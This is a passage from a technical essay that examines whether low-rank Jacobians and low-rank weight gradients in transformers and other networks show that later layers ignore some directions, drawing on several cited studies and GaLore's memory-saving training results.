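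Training reduced the effective rank of OLMo's Jacobian across all blocks from about 326 to about 42, or roughly eightfold. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained figure as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, which is true only when it is compared with the 4,006 for a single untrained block. Because of the ceiling, the true reduction could be more than eightfold.

The figures for all blocks describe the response to a change made before the first block, where only the embedding writes into the residual stream. In Llama, effective rank falls most steeply across the early blocks, so the response to a matrix that writes into the stream halfway through the model is spread over more directions. The figure of 6.7 therefore doesn't apply to most of the model's weights.

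Fernando and Guitchounts also investigated what produces the concentration. A matrix can have ordinary eigenvalues and still respond very unevenly. For example, the matrix

[[1, 10], [0, 1]]

has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. The entry 10 causes this, because it carries the second coordinate into the first with nothing coming back. In general, a matrix is non-normal if its eigenvectors are not perpendicular, and a Schur decomposition separates the eigenvalues from the one-way part, which here is the 10.

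The researchers applied this decomposition to each block's Jacobian and changed only the one-way part. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank for all blocks from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the effective rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random matrices of the same overall size raised the effective rank to about 216. The concentration therefore depends on both the size of the one-way part and how training arranges it, and the eigenvalues alone do not produce it.

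In Llama and trained OLMo, a block's strongest output directions usually overlapped little with the next block's strongest input directions. In Llama, the overlap between the top 64 of each was close to what two random sets would give, except for a rise at the final block. In trained OLMo, it was about twice the random level, but still only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Isolated tokens and averaged Jacobians

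The Jacobians in this study are exact derivatives of a simplified computation. Fernando and Guitchounts ran the last token's activation through a separate copy of the block as if it were the only token in the text, so its attention weight was always 1, whatever the activation. In the real model, changing the activation can also change how much the token attends to earlier ones, which the calculation leaves out.

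Isolation also changes the MLP's input. The MLP normally receives a stream that already contains information from earlier tokens, but in the isolated copy the attention output lacks that information, so the copy's output differs from the state that the next block received in the actual run. The chain rule requires each Jacobian to be taken at the state that the previous block produced, so the product of these Jacobians only approximates the model's response on that text.

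Measuring only at the last token also misses effects on later tokens, because no tokens follow it. A direction could therefore appear unused if it has no effect on the prediction at its own token, even though attention at the next token uses it.

Another problem is that Fernando and Guitchounts do not state whether they multiplied individual or averaged Jacobians for their main results. They computed 1,000 Jacobians per block and also averaged them into one. The appendix calculation uses the averages, and its results for Llama and Gemma nearly match the main ones, so the main results probably use averages too. OLMo's figures differ more, 55.5 against about 42. The two calculations multiply the blocks in opposite orders and discard small singular values along the way, which could account for some of the gap.

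Multiplying average Jacobians can make a direction look less used than it is, because responses of opposite sign cancel, but it can also make a direction look more used. Suppose that on one input, a change along v affects only the second neuron of a layer, and the next layer responds only to the first neuron. On another input, the change affects only the first neuron, and the next layer responds only to the second. The output doesn't respond to v on either input, but the two neurons' average responses are (½, ½), the next layer's average Jacobian is also (½, ½), and their product is ½.

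Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examine averaging directly. The Jacobian lens, from researchers at Anthropic, averages the derivatives from a middle layer to the final layer over many texts and token positions, including effects on later tokens. Ostrow and colleagues show that the averaged Jacobian's gain along a direction v equals the average size of the individual responses multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1. One is close to 1 if the responses point the same way at different later tokens, and the other if they agree across contexts. In symbols,

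‖J̄v‖ = ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v),

where J̄ is the averaged Jacobian, a is the average response size, and ρ_τ and ρ_c measure agreement across tokens and contexts.

An averaged Jacobian of this kind can understate the average gain along a direction but cannot overstate it. This guarantee applies to the average of complete derivatives from one layer to another, not to a product of separately averaged blocks. Ostrow and colleagues plotted the 100 largest singular values of individual and averaged Jacobians in four open language models to show how much averaging can change the spectrum. Their theoretical tests used toy tasks and two-layer transformers, so it is still unknown how much averaging altered the effective ranks of Llama, Gemma and OLMo.

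### Do only seven directions survive?

An effective rank of 6.7 does not imply either of two claims made by Fernando and Guitchounts. They write that in Llama, "of 4,096 input directions, only about seven survive end-to-end", and that this bounds how many independent features a forward pass can carry.

A Jacobian with one singular value of 140 and 4,095 equal to 1 has an effective rank of about 6.7, but it doesn't shrink input changes in any direction.

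A low effective rank does limit how many directions can come close to the strongest one. Effective rank on squares is never smaller than stable rank, so an effective rank of 6.7 implies

Σσₖ² ≤ 6.7 σ₁².

If n directions each have a gain of at least t times the largest, they add at least n t² σ₁² to the left side, so n ≤ 6.7 / t². At most 26 directions can have half the largest gain or more, and at most 670 can have a tenth of it or more. If the threshold is below about 4% of the largest gain, the formula allows all 4,096 directions to meet it.

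The measured spectra are steeper than the flat-tailed spectrum of the invented Jacobian. In the trained models, the singular values of the full product spread over several orders of magnitude. For Gemma, the full decomposition in the main analysis and the top 512 singular values alone in the appendix both gave 5.9, so the other 2,048 directions seem to contribute little to the sum of squares.

Even then, each of those directions could have a substantial effect. If the largest gain were 1,000, another 2,048 directions with a gain of 1 would add only about 0.2% to the sum of squares. Large leading gains are plausible because Fernando and Guitchounts found that the learned one-way parts increase the overall size of the full product by several orders of magnitude.

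The multiplied Jacobians for Llama and OLMo cannot show which directions the network ignores, because keeping only 512 singular values sets the other 3,584 to zero whatever the network does. The products also end at the final state of the residual stream, so they would not identify a direction that reaches that state but has no effect on the output scores.

### Freezing the nonlinearities

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports low rank for a different matrix, the detached Jacobian. Golden ran a model on a text, then froze the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factor in each activation function at their values for that text. The models he studied have no biases in their linear layers, so with these quantities fixed they become linear functions of the input embeddings.

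The detached Jacobian is the matrix of that frozen network. It consists of one block J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and together the blocks reproduce the model's final output vector:

y = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error of this reconstruction was about one in a million. Golden demonstrated the method on several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

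The function y = x² shows how a detached Jacobian differs from a true one. If we write it as x times x and freeze one factor at x = 3, the detached derivative is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct output, 9. But the true derivative is 6, so if x rises by 0.1, y rises by about 0.6, twice the 0.3 that the detached derivative gives. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input for which he computes it.

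Whether a direction counts as ignored can depend on whether the true or the detached Jacobian is used. A normalisation layer divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the output essentially unchanged. The true Jacobian therefore maps the vector's direction to zero. The detached Jacobian treats the size as fixed and does not map that direction to zero, because it must reproduce the output. Changing the weights changes the activations, and therefore the factors that the detached Jacobian holds fixed, so the effect of a weight change depends on the true Jacobian.

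In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the stable rank of the detached Jacobian from the embeddings to a given layer fell steadily with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts say it ended at about 1 to 3, and they treat the agreement with their own results as strong evidence that the narrowing is real. The agreement is some evidence, because Golden computed the matrix for one text at a time and included contributions from other tokens, so neither averaging nor isolated tokens can explain his result.

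The figures of 1 to 3 and 6.7 are not directly comparable, because stable rank is lower than the other measure unless all the non-zero singular values are equal. Both studies find that a few directions dominate.

### Skip connections and the weakest directions

Skip connections make it hard for a single block to erase anything. Since a block's Jacobian is I + R, with R the derivative of what the block adds, the length of the response to any unit direction u satisfies

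‖(I + R)u‖ ≥ 1 − ‖Ru‖.

If R maps every unit vector to a vector of length at most 0.5, adding R to the identity leaves every vector with at least half its original length. Feng and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why skip connections preserve rank before training, when the added term is usually small. The last block of untrained OLMo has an effective rank of about 4,006 out of 4,096, which fits this account.

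Training weakens this protection because R grows. At the ResNet-50 layer where rank fell from 530 to 119, the block's own contribution grew from about 0.51 to 0.96 times the size of the vector it was added to. In Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts divided the size of R by the size of the whole Jacobian, measuring each as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the depth of the model. In the early blocks, the learned part is therefore much larger than the copy, and the inequality no longer guarantees that every direction gets through.

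Even a large R need not erase any direction completely, because it would have to cancel the copy exactly along that direction. The best available evidence of how close trained blocks come to such cancellation is the condition number, which Fernando and Guitchounts define as the largest singular value divided by the smallest. They computed it for each sample and took the median, so it is not affected by averaging Jacobians across samples.

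In Llama's middle blocks, the condition number is between about 100 and 1,000. The gain in the weakest direction is therefore between 0.1% and 1% of the gain in the strongest. The condition number is about a million in the first five blocks, and it rises again to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. This later rise comes mainly from the smallest singular value, which shrinks while the largest stays fairly stable. These last blocks therefore nearly erase some direction, despite the skip connection.

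It is unclear how many directions have a tiny gain, because the condition number is the same whether one does or a thousand do. Fernando and Guitchounts also report participation ratios for single blocks, ranging from 9 to 1,860, but these too are mostly determined by the strong directions.

The calculation also cannot establish that any gain is exactly zero. The blocks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about one part in 8 million, so rounding can distort a gain of one millionth of the largest. Feng and colleagues chose a cut-off of about 0.0005 for a matrix with 4,096 singular values, and at least one direction in each of these blocks would count as lost under it.

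Ostrow and colleagues include effects on later tokens, which the single-token Jacobians omit, but their published spectra stop at the 100th singular value. None of these studies identifies a direction with exactly zero gain in a trained language model, or counts the directions whose gain falls below a fixed threshold once later tokens are included.

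## Are the same directions ignored on every input?

The ignored directions may differ from input to input. A network uses the same weights for every input, so a direction leaves weights undetermined only if later layers ignore it on every input in the dataset. Most of the low ranks in the previous section describe one input at a time or an average over inputs, and neither shows whether different inputs have the same ignored directions. Existing comparisons between inputs mainly concern the directions with the strongest responses.

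### Three inputs, each with rank one

Suppose that in the earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂), a third of the inputs switch on both neurons, a third only the first, and a third only the second. The Jacobian of y with respect to p is then (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each has rank 1, so every input has a direction with no first-order effect. That direction is (1, −1) when both neurons are on, (0, 1) when only the first is on, and (1, 0) when only the second is on.

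The Jacobian Gram matrix is the average of the three products JᵀJ:

K = ⅓ ([[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]) = ⅓ [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are 1, along (1, 1), and 1/3, along (1, −1). Neither is zero, so no direction is ignored on every input. Raising p₁ by 0.1 and lowering p₂ by 0.1 confirms the smaller eigenvalue. The output stays the same when both neurons are on, rises by 0.1 when only the first is on, and falls by 0.1 when only the second is on. The average squared change is 0.02/3 and the squared length of the step is 0.02, so their ratio is 1/3.

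The gap can be much larger in a wide layer. Suppose the output is the sum of 4,096 ReLU neurons, and each neuron is on for half of the inputs, independently of the others. Each input's Jacobian is a single row of ones and zeros, so 4,095 perpendicular directions have no first-order effect on the output for that input. But K has one eigenvalue of about 1,024 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 0.25. These are all positive, so again no direction is ignored on every input.

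The average rank of the individual Jacobians can't tell us whether the same directions are ignored on every input. In the two-neuron network the average rank is 1, while K has rank 2. The local rank in *Learning to Compress* is the average rank of the Jacobians from the network's input to a given layer. It fell late in training in two small networks, one trained on synthetic Gaussian data and the other on handwritten digits. It would have fallen in the same way whether the newly ignored directions were the same on every input or different for each one.

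### When a loss of rank carries back to earlier layers

A loss of rank in a later step does not always carry back to earlier layers. Bushnaq and colleagues state that it does, which would mean that one narrow step late in a network frees weights in every layer before it. The two-neuron network is a counterexample, and the gap in rank can be much larger in a wide layer. In the network with 4,096 neurons, the Gram matrix for the last step has rank 1, but including the ReLUs raises the rank to 4,096.

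The chain rule shows where the claim fails. Write J(x) = B(x)A(x), where A(x) and B(x) are the Jacobians of the earlier and later parts of the stretch. Suppose B(x)w = 0 for every input. If the layers have equal width, each input then has an unresponsive direction at the earlier layer. If A(x) is invertible, A(x)⁻¹w is such a direction; otherwise, A(x) itself sends some direction to zero. But A(x)⁻¹w usually changes with x, and weights are left undetermined in this way only if the same direction is unresponsive on every input in the dataset.

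For layers of equal width, the claim therefore holds when A is the same on every input. This happens, for example, when the map between the two layers is linear, or when each ReLU between them is either on for every input in the dataset or off for every input.

A weaker condition is enough for a single layer of ReLUs. If w involves only synchronised neurons, which are on for exactly the same inputs, the ReLUs either pass w unchanged or send it to zero, so w is ignored before the ReLUs as well as after them. In the example, the direction (1, −1) is ignored after the ReLUs but not before them, because each neuron is sometimes on without the other.

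If the first step ignores a direction u on every input in the dataset, so that A(x)u = 0, then B(x)A(x)u = 0 on every input too, and no extra condition is needed. The direction stays ignored however many layers follow.

The claim can fail even in a linear network if the layers have different widths. Suppose a network copies a single number p into two neurons and then adds them, so that y = 2p. The last step ignores changes in the direction (1, −1), but copying p never produces such a change, so the output still responds to p. The rank of a constant A does limit the rank of the Jacobian from an earlier layer to the output, but if that layer's width is no greater than the limit, it need not have any ignored direction.

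In a transformer, the Jacobian of a block is I + R(x), where R(x) is the derivative of what the block adds to the residual stream. Suppose that everything after a certain block ignores w, so that B(x)w = 0. One block earlier, the response to w is

B(x)(I + R(x))w = B(x)R(x)w.

The copied part disappears, leaving only the effect of what the block computes from w. If the block computes nothing from w, R(x)w is zero and w is also ignored one block earlier. Otherwise R(x)w can vary with the input. It may also be large, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that the learned part of many blocks in Llama is comparable in size to the copy or larger.

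### Averaging before or after squaring

Responses of opposite sign cancel in an average Jacobian but not in K. In the example with three kinds of input, the average Jacobian is (2/3, 2/3), which maps (1, −1) to zero, although (1, −1) is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1/3.

The two calculations differ by a variance. If J̄ is the average Jacobian over n inputs, then

uᵀKu = ‖J̄u‖² + (1/n) Σₓ ‖(J(x) − J̄)u‖².

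The first term comes from the response the inputs share, and the second from their differences. A direction u cannot be an ignored direction if J̄u is nonzero, but it may still have a large effect on every input when J̄u is zero.

The two results diverge further as the dataset grows. If the responses to u all have length 1 but point in unrelated directions, their average over 1,000 inputs has a length of only about 0.03 and keeps shrinking as more inputs are added, while their average squared length stays at 1. Adding inputs can therefore make J̄ look closer to low rank, but it can't lower the rank of K.

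Averaging can also have the opposite effect. Ostrow and colleagues construct a set of Jacobians with identical, steeply falling singular values, but assign the values to directions at random for each input. With ten directions, and each gain smaller than the one before by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, the gains on any one input run from 0.37 down to 0.00005, and the effective rank on squares is about 1.6. As the number of inputs grows, all ten singular values of J̄ approach 0.058, so its effective rank approaches 10. K also becomes flat, with a root-mean-square gain of about 0.125 in every direction. Most directions have little effect at any one input, but none is ignored or favoured across the whole dataset.

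### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding directions in the residual stream that make a language model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they compute

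J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at position t′. The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. In practice the default version for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding gives one direction, called a lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary.

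The derivatives include changes in attention by default, so they capture the effect of a change at one token even if it alters only how much later tokens attend to that token. The researchers also tested a version with the attention patterns held fixed, which would miss that effect.

Opposite effects should cancel in a token's lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this vector is the direction that raises the token's score most steeply on average across contexts, to first order. If adding it raises the score in one context and lowers it equally in another, the average gain is zero. But a weight change with the same effects would alter the network's behaviour in both contexts, so it would not be free.

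The published procedure cancels opposite responses even within one sequence. For each entry of the output stream, it places a gradient of 1 at every token position and propagates the gradients back together. The result at position t sums the derivatives over all later positions. If a change raises an output entry at one later token and lowers it at the next, the two derivatives cancel in this sum before they can be squared. One therefore cannot recover K from the lens's matrices, even from the separate matrices for each sequence.

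Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians of individual samples are sometimes heavy-tailed, with a few much larger than the rest, so the choice of average can matter. They tried taking the median of each matrix entry and considered leaving out positions or sequences with unusually large values. The variants they compared performed fairly consistently. They also varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000, and the lens beat two older methods with as few as 10. Directions estimated from so few sequences work on other text, so different contexts must share a substantial part of their response. But the tests depend on the highest-ranked words and on deliberate changes along lens vectors, so they provide little evidence about the weakest directions.

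The median change across sequences would be a poor test for ignored directions. If a change along u moves an output entry by 1 on 499 sequences and by 0 on the other 501, the median is 0 even though u affects the output on nearly half of the sequences. Discarding outliers has a similar risk, since they may be the only sequences on which a direction matters.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens vectors at a layer typically span the whole residual stream, which requires J_ℓ to have full rank. Taken literally, this means that no direction is ignored on their corpus, because any direction with a non-zero average response also has a non-zero average squared response. But rounding and sampling noise would be enough to give a matrix full rank. They also say that in roughly the first third of the layers the lens vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, presumably to a good approximation. Directions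 orthogonal to that subspace may have little effect in any context, or they may have large effects that cancel in the average, and we cannot tell which from J_ℓ alone.

The network does not necessarily ignore what the lens leaves out, either. At any layer, a combination of a few lens vectors accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that an averaged Jacobian does not constrain this share. In their example, the network responds equally strongly to two directions, but the response to the second changes sign between contexts and from one later token to the next. The averaged Jacobian therefore keeps only the first direction, even when nearly all of the activation variance lies along the second.

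### Overlap between inputs

Ostrow and colleagues also compared the Jacobians of different inputs directly. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open language models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B), from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next token. The inputs came from 96 texts in 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, mathematics, poems, contracts and recipes.

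For each Jacobian they took the 100 strongest singular directions, separately on the input and output sides, and measured how far apart the resulting subspaces were. If θ₁, …, θ₁₀₀ are the angles between two such subspaces, the distance is

√(2 Σₖ sin²θₖ).

The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and about 14.1 for perpendicular ones. A two-dimensional map shows the distances between subspaces, with one point for each Jacobian and one for the average. The map gives an impression of how scattered the subspaces are, but doesn't show how much they overlap compared with chance.

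The average of cos²θₖ would be easier to interpret. It is 1 for identical subspaces, and for random ones it is about 100 divided by the width of the stream, or 2.4% at a width of 4,096. By this measure, subspaces can overlap considerably even when the distance between them is near the maximum. For example, a distance of 13 corresponds to an average of about 15%, more than six times the chance level.

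Measuring precisely how much the strongest directions of different inputs overlap would settle the question only if those directions together filled the whole space, because then no direction would be ignored on every input. If they coincided, the remaining directions might have no effect, or they might have moderate effects on every input. These Jacobians also cover only effects at the next token, not at the token itself or at tokens further ahead.

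In a separate experiment, Ostrow and colleagues measured how well responses agree across contexts in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Some tokens displayed the values of three hidden binary variables, and a key in the preceding token determined whether a displayed value was true or flipped. One variable was flipped half the time. An optimal predictor's responses to that variable cancel on average, so their agreement is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trained transformers' agreement was much higher. The other two variables were rarely or never flipped, and for these the transformers' agreement was lower than the optimal predictor's.

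The researchers suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that does not depend on context. If larger models share this bias, averaging their Jacobians may cause less cancellation than in the worst case. The experiment concerned directions that encode variables the network needs, so it provides little evidence about how many other directions the network ignores.

Indirect evidence also comes from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) compares the Jacobian from a layer's activations to the output with the principal components of those activations, the directions in which they vary most. During training, a relatively small number of components came to account for a significant fraction of the Jacobian's variance. Because principal components describe the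 activations of many images at once, this suggests that images share many of their responsive directions.

*Credit Assignment* attributes this to training, which exposes later layers only to activations from a limited region. But that doesn't force their response to other directions to zero, because without weight decay, the weights applied to an unused direction keep their random initial values. And if a few directions account for a significant fraction of the variance, there can still be a small response in every other direction.

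In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) differentiated a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights. They found a large set of directions in the space of all the weights along which a change to the initial weights survives training almost unaltered. Changes in these directions have virtually no effect on the network's outputs for data like the training data, but they do affect its outputs for data far from it. The sets overlapped substantially between networks that started from different random weights.

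This supports the idea that many inputs leave the same freedom in the weights, but it does not show that ignored output directions are the cause. Activations that span too few dimensions also leave weights free. Belrose and Scherlis found that the structure depends on the input data and hardly at all on the labels, which fits this second explanation well. For instance, if a pixel is black in every image, the first-layer weights that multiply it are free whatever the labels are. The same weights would be free from any starting point, which could also explain some of the overlap between networks.

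### A test with held-out inputs

A more decisive test would compute K on larger and larger sets of inputs and count the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. If the count levelled off at 3,000 in a stream of width 4,096, the other 1,096 directions would be candidates for directions ignored on every input. If it kept rising towards 4,096, the ignored directions would differ between inputs.

Small samples make directions look ignored when they are not. The rank of K cannot exceed the sum of the ranks of the individual Jacobians. When the output is a single number, each Jacobian has rank at most 1. With 1,000 inputs, at least 3,096 of K's 4,096 eigenvalues are therefore zero, even if the network responds equally strongly to every direction on average.

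Researchers therefore need to choose the candidate directions on one set of inputs and measure ‖J(x)u‖² for each direction u on a second set. In the network that responds equally to all directions on average, the 3,096 directions that appeared to be ignored on the first set would have the same average response on the second set as any other direction. The second set is also needed when the eigenvalues are small but not zero, because the calculation picks out directions whose response happened to be low on the first set.

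Rare uses are harder to detect. Suppose that 100 directions each matter on one input in 10,000, independently. A sample of 1,000 inputs would reveal about 10 of them, a sample of 10,000 about 63, and a sample of 100,000 almost all. With a few thousand inputs, the count of directions that matter could easily appear to have levelled off. If a direction has no effect on any of 1,000 independent held-out inputs, it may still matter on up to about 0.3% of inputs, at 95% confidence. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so 1,000 tokens from a few documents would support a weaker conclusion. Publishing the largest held-out response for each direction would also help, since an average can hide a single large one.

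Estimating K need not take much compute. The Jacobian lens requires one backward pass per output entry for each sequence, or 4,096 passes at a width of 4,096. K can instead be estimated by propagating back a vector g of random signs, chosen independently for every output entry and token position. Let J be the Jacobian from one token position to the outputs at that position and all later ones. The backward pass returns Jᵀg, and the average of (Jᵀg)(Jᵀg)ᵀ over random choices of g is JᵀJ. Because the signs are independent, the responses at different later tokens do not cancel on average, whereas they can under the lens, which uses identical gradients at those tokens.

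One backward pass gives such a vector for every token position in the sequence. A corpus the size of the lens's, 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, would yield 128,000 vectors from 1,000 passes. Apart from rounding error, each vector is perpendicular to every direction ignored on the whole corpus, so the zero eigenvalues of K stay zero under random sampling.

The choice of text matters as much as the amount. A direction with no effect in English prose may have one in Arabic or in database queries. With a varied collection, like the 16 datasets that Ostrow and colleagues used, researchers could find candidate directions on 15 datasets and test them on the remaining one.

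## Do low-rank weight gradients show that later layers ignore some directions?

Low-rank weight gradients do not show that later layers ignore some directions, because the rank can also be low in a network whose later layers respond to every direction. Ignored directions do lower the rank, since the training loss has no gradient for weights that write into them. Most of the measurements come from research on training language models with less memory, and work from 2025 suggests these gradients are less concentrated than the early papers assumed.

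### The gradient as a sum over tokens

For each token t, backpropagation computes a vector δₜ, whose entries are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of the preactivation pₜ. By the chain rule,

δₜ = Jₜᵀ eₜ,

where Jₜ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to pₜ, including the outputs at later tokens, and eₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. Because pₜ = W fₜ, the weight gradient for a batch of N tokens is

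G = (1/N) Σₜ δₜ fₜᵀ.

To find the part of G that concerns a single output direction u, multiply by uᵀ:

uᵀG = (1/N) Σₜ (eₜ · Jₜu) fₜᵀ.

If later layers ignore u, then Jₜu is zero at every token, and uᵀG is zero for every batch drawn from the dataset. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,000 ignored directions therefore has a gradient of rank at most 3,096.

Although a low-rank gradient doesn't prove that later layers ignore any directions, a high-rank one limits how many they can ignore. If a layer's output has 4,096 dimensions and the gradient has rank 4,000, later layers ignore at most 96 directions. Random variation between batches doesn't weaken this argument, because no term in any batch's gradient has a component along an ignored direction. Rounding error does weaken it, because it can give a matrix full rank by itself.

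### Low rank without ignored directions

Suppose that two tokens have the same activation f, and that their backpropagated vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient is

G = ½ (1, 0)ᵀfᵀ + ½ (0, 1)ᵀfᵀ = ½ (1, 1)ᵀfᵀ.

Both rows of the weight gradient equal f/2, so it has rank 1 and its component along (1, −1) is zero. But both output directions matter. Moving p by a small step ε(1, −1) raises the loss on the first token by ε and lowers it on the second by ε. These changes cancel in the average, so the training loss doesn't change to first order, but the outputs at both tokens do. A weight change in this direction would therefore raise the behavioural loss.

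Cancellation is most extreme at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient over the whole dataset is zero. Its rank is then also zero, no matter how many directions the network uses. The Jacobian Gram matrix K avoids this problem because it squares each response before averaging.

In the two-token example, G would have rank 1 whatever the backpropagated vectors were, because both tokens have the same activation. In general, the rank of G cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the activations span. It also cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a batch of 500 tokens gives a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix a gradient of rank 500 or less.

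Good predictions also lower the gradient's effective rank. With the usual loss for language models, the error for one prediction is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. Its length is at most about 0.0014 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, and about 1.4 when the model is confidently wrong. In the last MLP, where a token affects only its own prediction, if a batch has 9,950 predictions with errors that small and 50 confident mistakes, the gradient consists almost entirely of the 50 terms from the mistakes.

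Some networks have low-rank gradients because later layers ignore directions. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* that the gradient in a network without nonlinearities is a product of the later weights, the output errors and the earlier weights. If such a network sorts images into ten classes, its output has ten entries, so later layers respond to at most ten independent directions of any earlier layer, and the gradient has rank ten or less.

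Their survey also plots how far the weights move from their initial values in the second-to-last layer of four image classifiers, three of them nonlinear. In each, only a small portion of the singular values of the change grow, and the rest stay close to zero. All four networks were trained on ten-class datasets, so the narrow output is an obvious possible explanation. That explanation would not apply to a language model, whose output has an entry for every token in a large vocabulary. Balzano and colleagues note that the theory of how such structure emerges is almost entirely limited to linear networks.

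### GaLore

The best-known use of low-rank gradients is GaLore (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a training method that saves memory. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and these can take more memory than the weights themselves. GaLore keeps the averages only for the strongest directions of the gradient.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m ≤ n, the method computes the singular value decomposition of the current gradient G and stores the left singular vectors with the r largest singular values as the columns of a matrix P. At each step it passes PᵀG, which has only r rows, to Adam, then multiplies Adam's result by P to get the full-size update. In the main experiments it recomputed P every 200 steps. When a matrix has more rows than columns, the method projects the input side instead, so it discards input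 directions rather than output directions.

Adam normally stores 2mn numbers, while GaLore stores mr for P and 2nr for the averages. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and r = 512, that is 3.1 million numbers instead of 8.4 million, or 62.5% fewer. This matches the largest saving that Zhao and colleagues report at this rank.

The table compares GaLore with ordinary training on C4, a large collection of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The memory figures cover weights and optimiser states. The 7B runs used 8-bit versions of both optimisers.

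| Model size | Rank / width | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, GaLore | Memory, ordinary | Memory, GaLore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 128 / 256 | 34.06 | 34.88 | 0.36 GB | 0.24 GB |
| 130M | 256 / 768 | 25.08 | 25.36 | 0.76 GB | 0.52 GB |
| 350M | 256 / 1,024 | 18.80 | 18.95 | 2.06 GB | 1.22 GB |
| 1B | 512 / 2,048 | 15.56 | 15.64 | 7.80 GB | 4.38 GB |
| 7B | 1,024 / 4,096 | 14.61 | 14.65 | 26 GB | 18 GB |

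GaLore came close to ordinary training while dropping half to three quarters of the directions at any one time, though the 7B comparison was a single trial without tuning. The dropped directions may still have mattered, because GaLore could restore them when it next refreshed its subspace. With a refresh every 200 steps, a run of 100,000 steps uses 500 subspaces, and their combined updates can have full rank.

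Zhao and colleagues consider the switching essential, because with a fixed P the weights could change only along r directions. In their tests on a 130M model, refreshing P too rarely or too often slowed convergence, although any interval from 50 to 1,000 steps gave similar results. If later layers ignored the same output directions throughout training, and P already covered the rest, refreshing P would not have helped.

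### What the theorem assumes

Zhao and colleagues also proved that gradients become low-rank during training, under certain conditions. They considered networks that include ReLU networks without biases. For squared error, the (negative) gradient on one example is

(Jᵀy − JᵀJWf) fᵀ,

where y is the target output. This is δfᵀ with the error written out. The average over N examples has the form

G = (1/N) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ), with Bᵢ = JᵢᵀJᵢ and Cᵢ = fᵢfᵢᵀ.

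Their lemma assumes that Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ stop changing after some step, while W continues to change. The Hessian of this loss, S, is the average of the Kronecker products of Cᵢ and Bᵢ. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies the part of the gradient along an eigenvector of S by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The parts with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. If ηλ is 0.01 for one part and 0.001 for another, 1,000 steps leave 0.004% of the first and 37% of the second. As the gradient concentrates on the parts that shrink slowest, its stable rank can fall.

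A gradient that becomes low-rank in this way is therefore poor evidence that later layers ignore some directions. The parts of the gradient that vanish first correspond to the weight changes that affect the output most, and they vanish because training has already fitted them.

Zhao and colleagues add a corollary to estimate how low the rank becomes. It assumes that every Bᵢ has full rank, which means that later layers respond to every output direction on every example. They justify this by arguing that the vocabulary is often far larger than the width of a layer. The corollary also assumes that the activations span only N′ of their n dimensions. The gradient is then a sum of N′ rank-one terms, so its rank is at most N′. This bound is correct, and it comes entirely from the activations. Because the corollary assumes that later layers ignore no directions, it cannot be evidence that they ignore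 some.

The corollary makes the stronger claim that the stable rank eventually falls to n/2 or less, which doesn't follow. The argument relies on the lemma for the claim that the gradient ends up dominated by its part in the zero-eigenvalue space of S. That space consists of weights that act only on input directions missing from every activation. But every term of the gradient ends in fᵢᵀ, so its part in that space is zero. Zhao and colleagues mention a zero part as a rare failure case of the lemma, but it always occurs under the corollary's assumptions.

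A 4 × 4 matrix gives a counterexample. Three examples have activations along the first three axes, one per axis, and the later layers copy p unchanged. Each example starts with an error of length 1 along the same axis as its activation. The gradient is initially one third of a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each step shrinks all three errors by the same factor, so the gradient's stable rank stays at 3, above the claimed limit of 2.

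Transformers fall outside this theorem. Zhao and colleagues give a separate argument for the first matrix of a transformer's MLP.

### How much of the gradient is discarded
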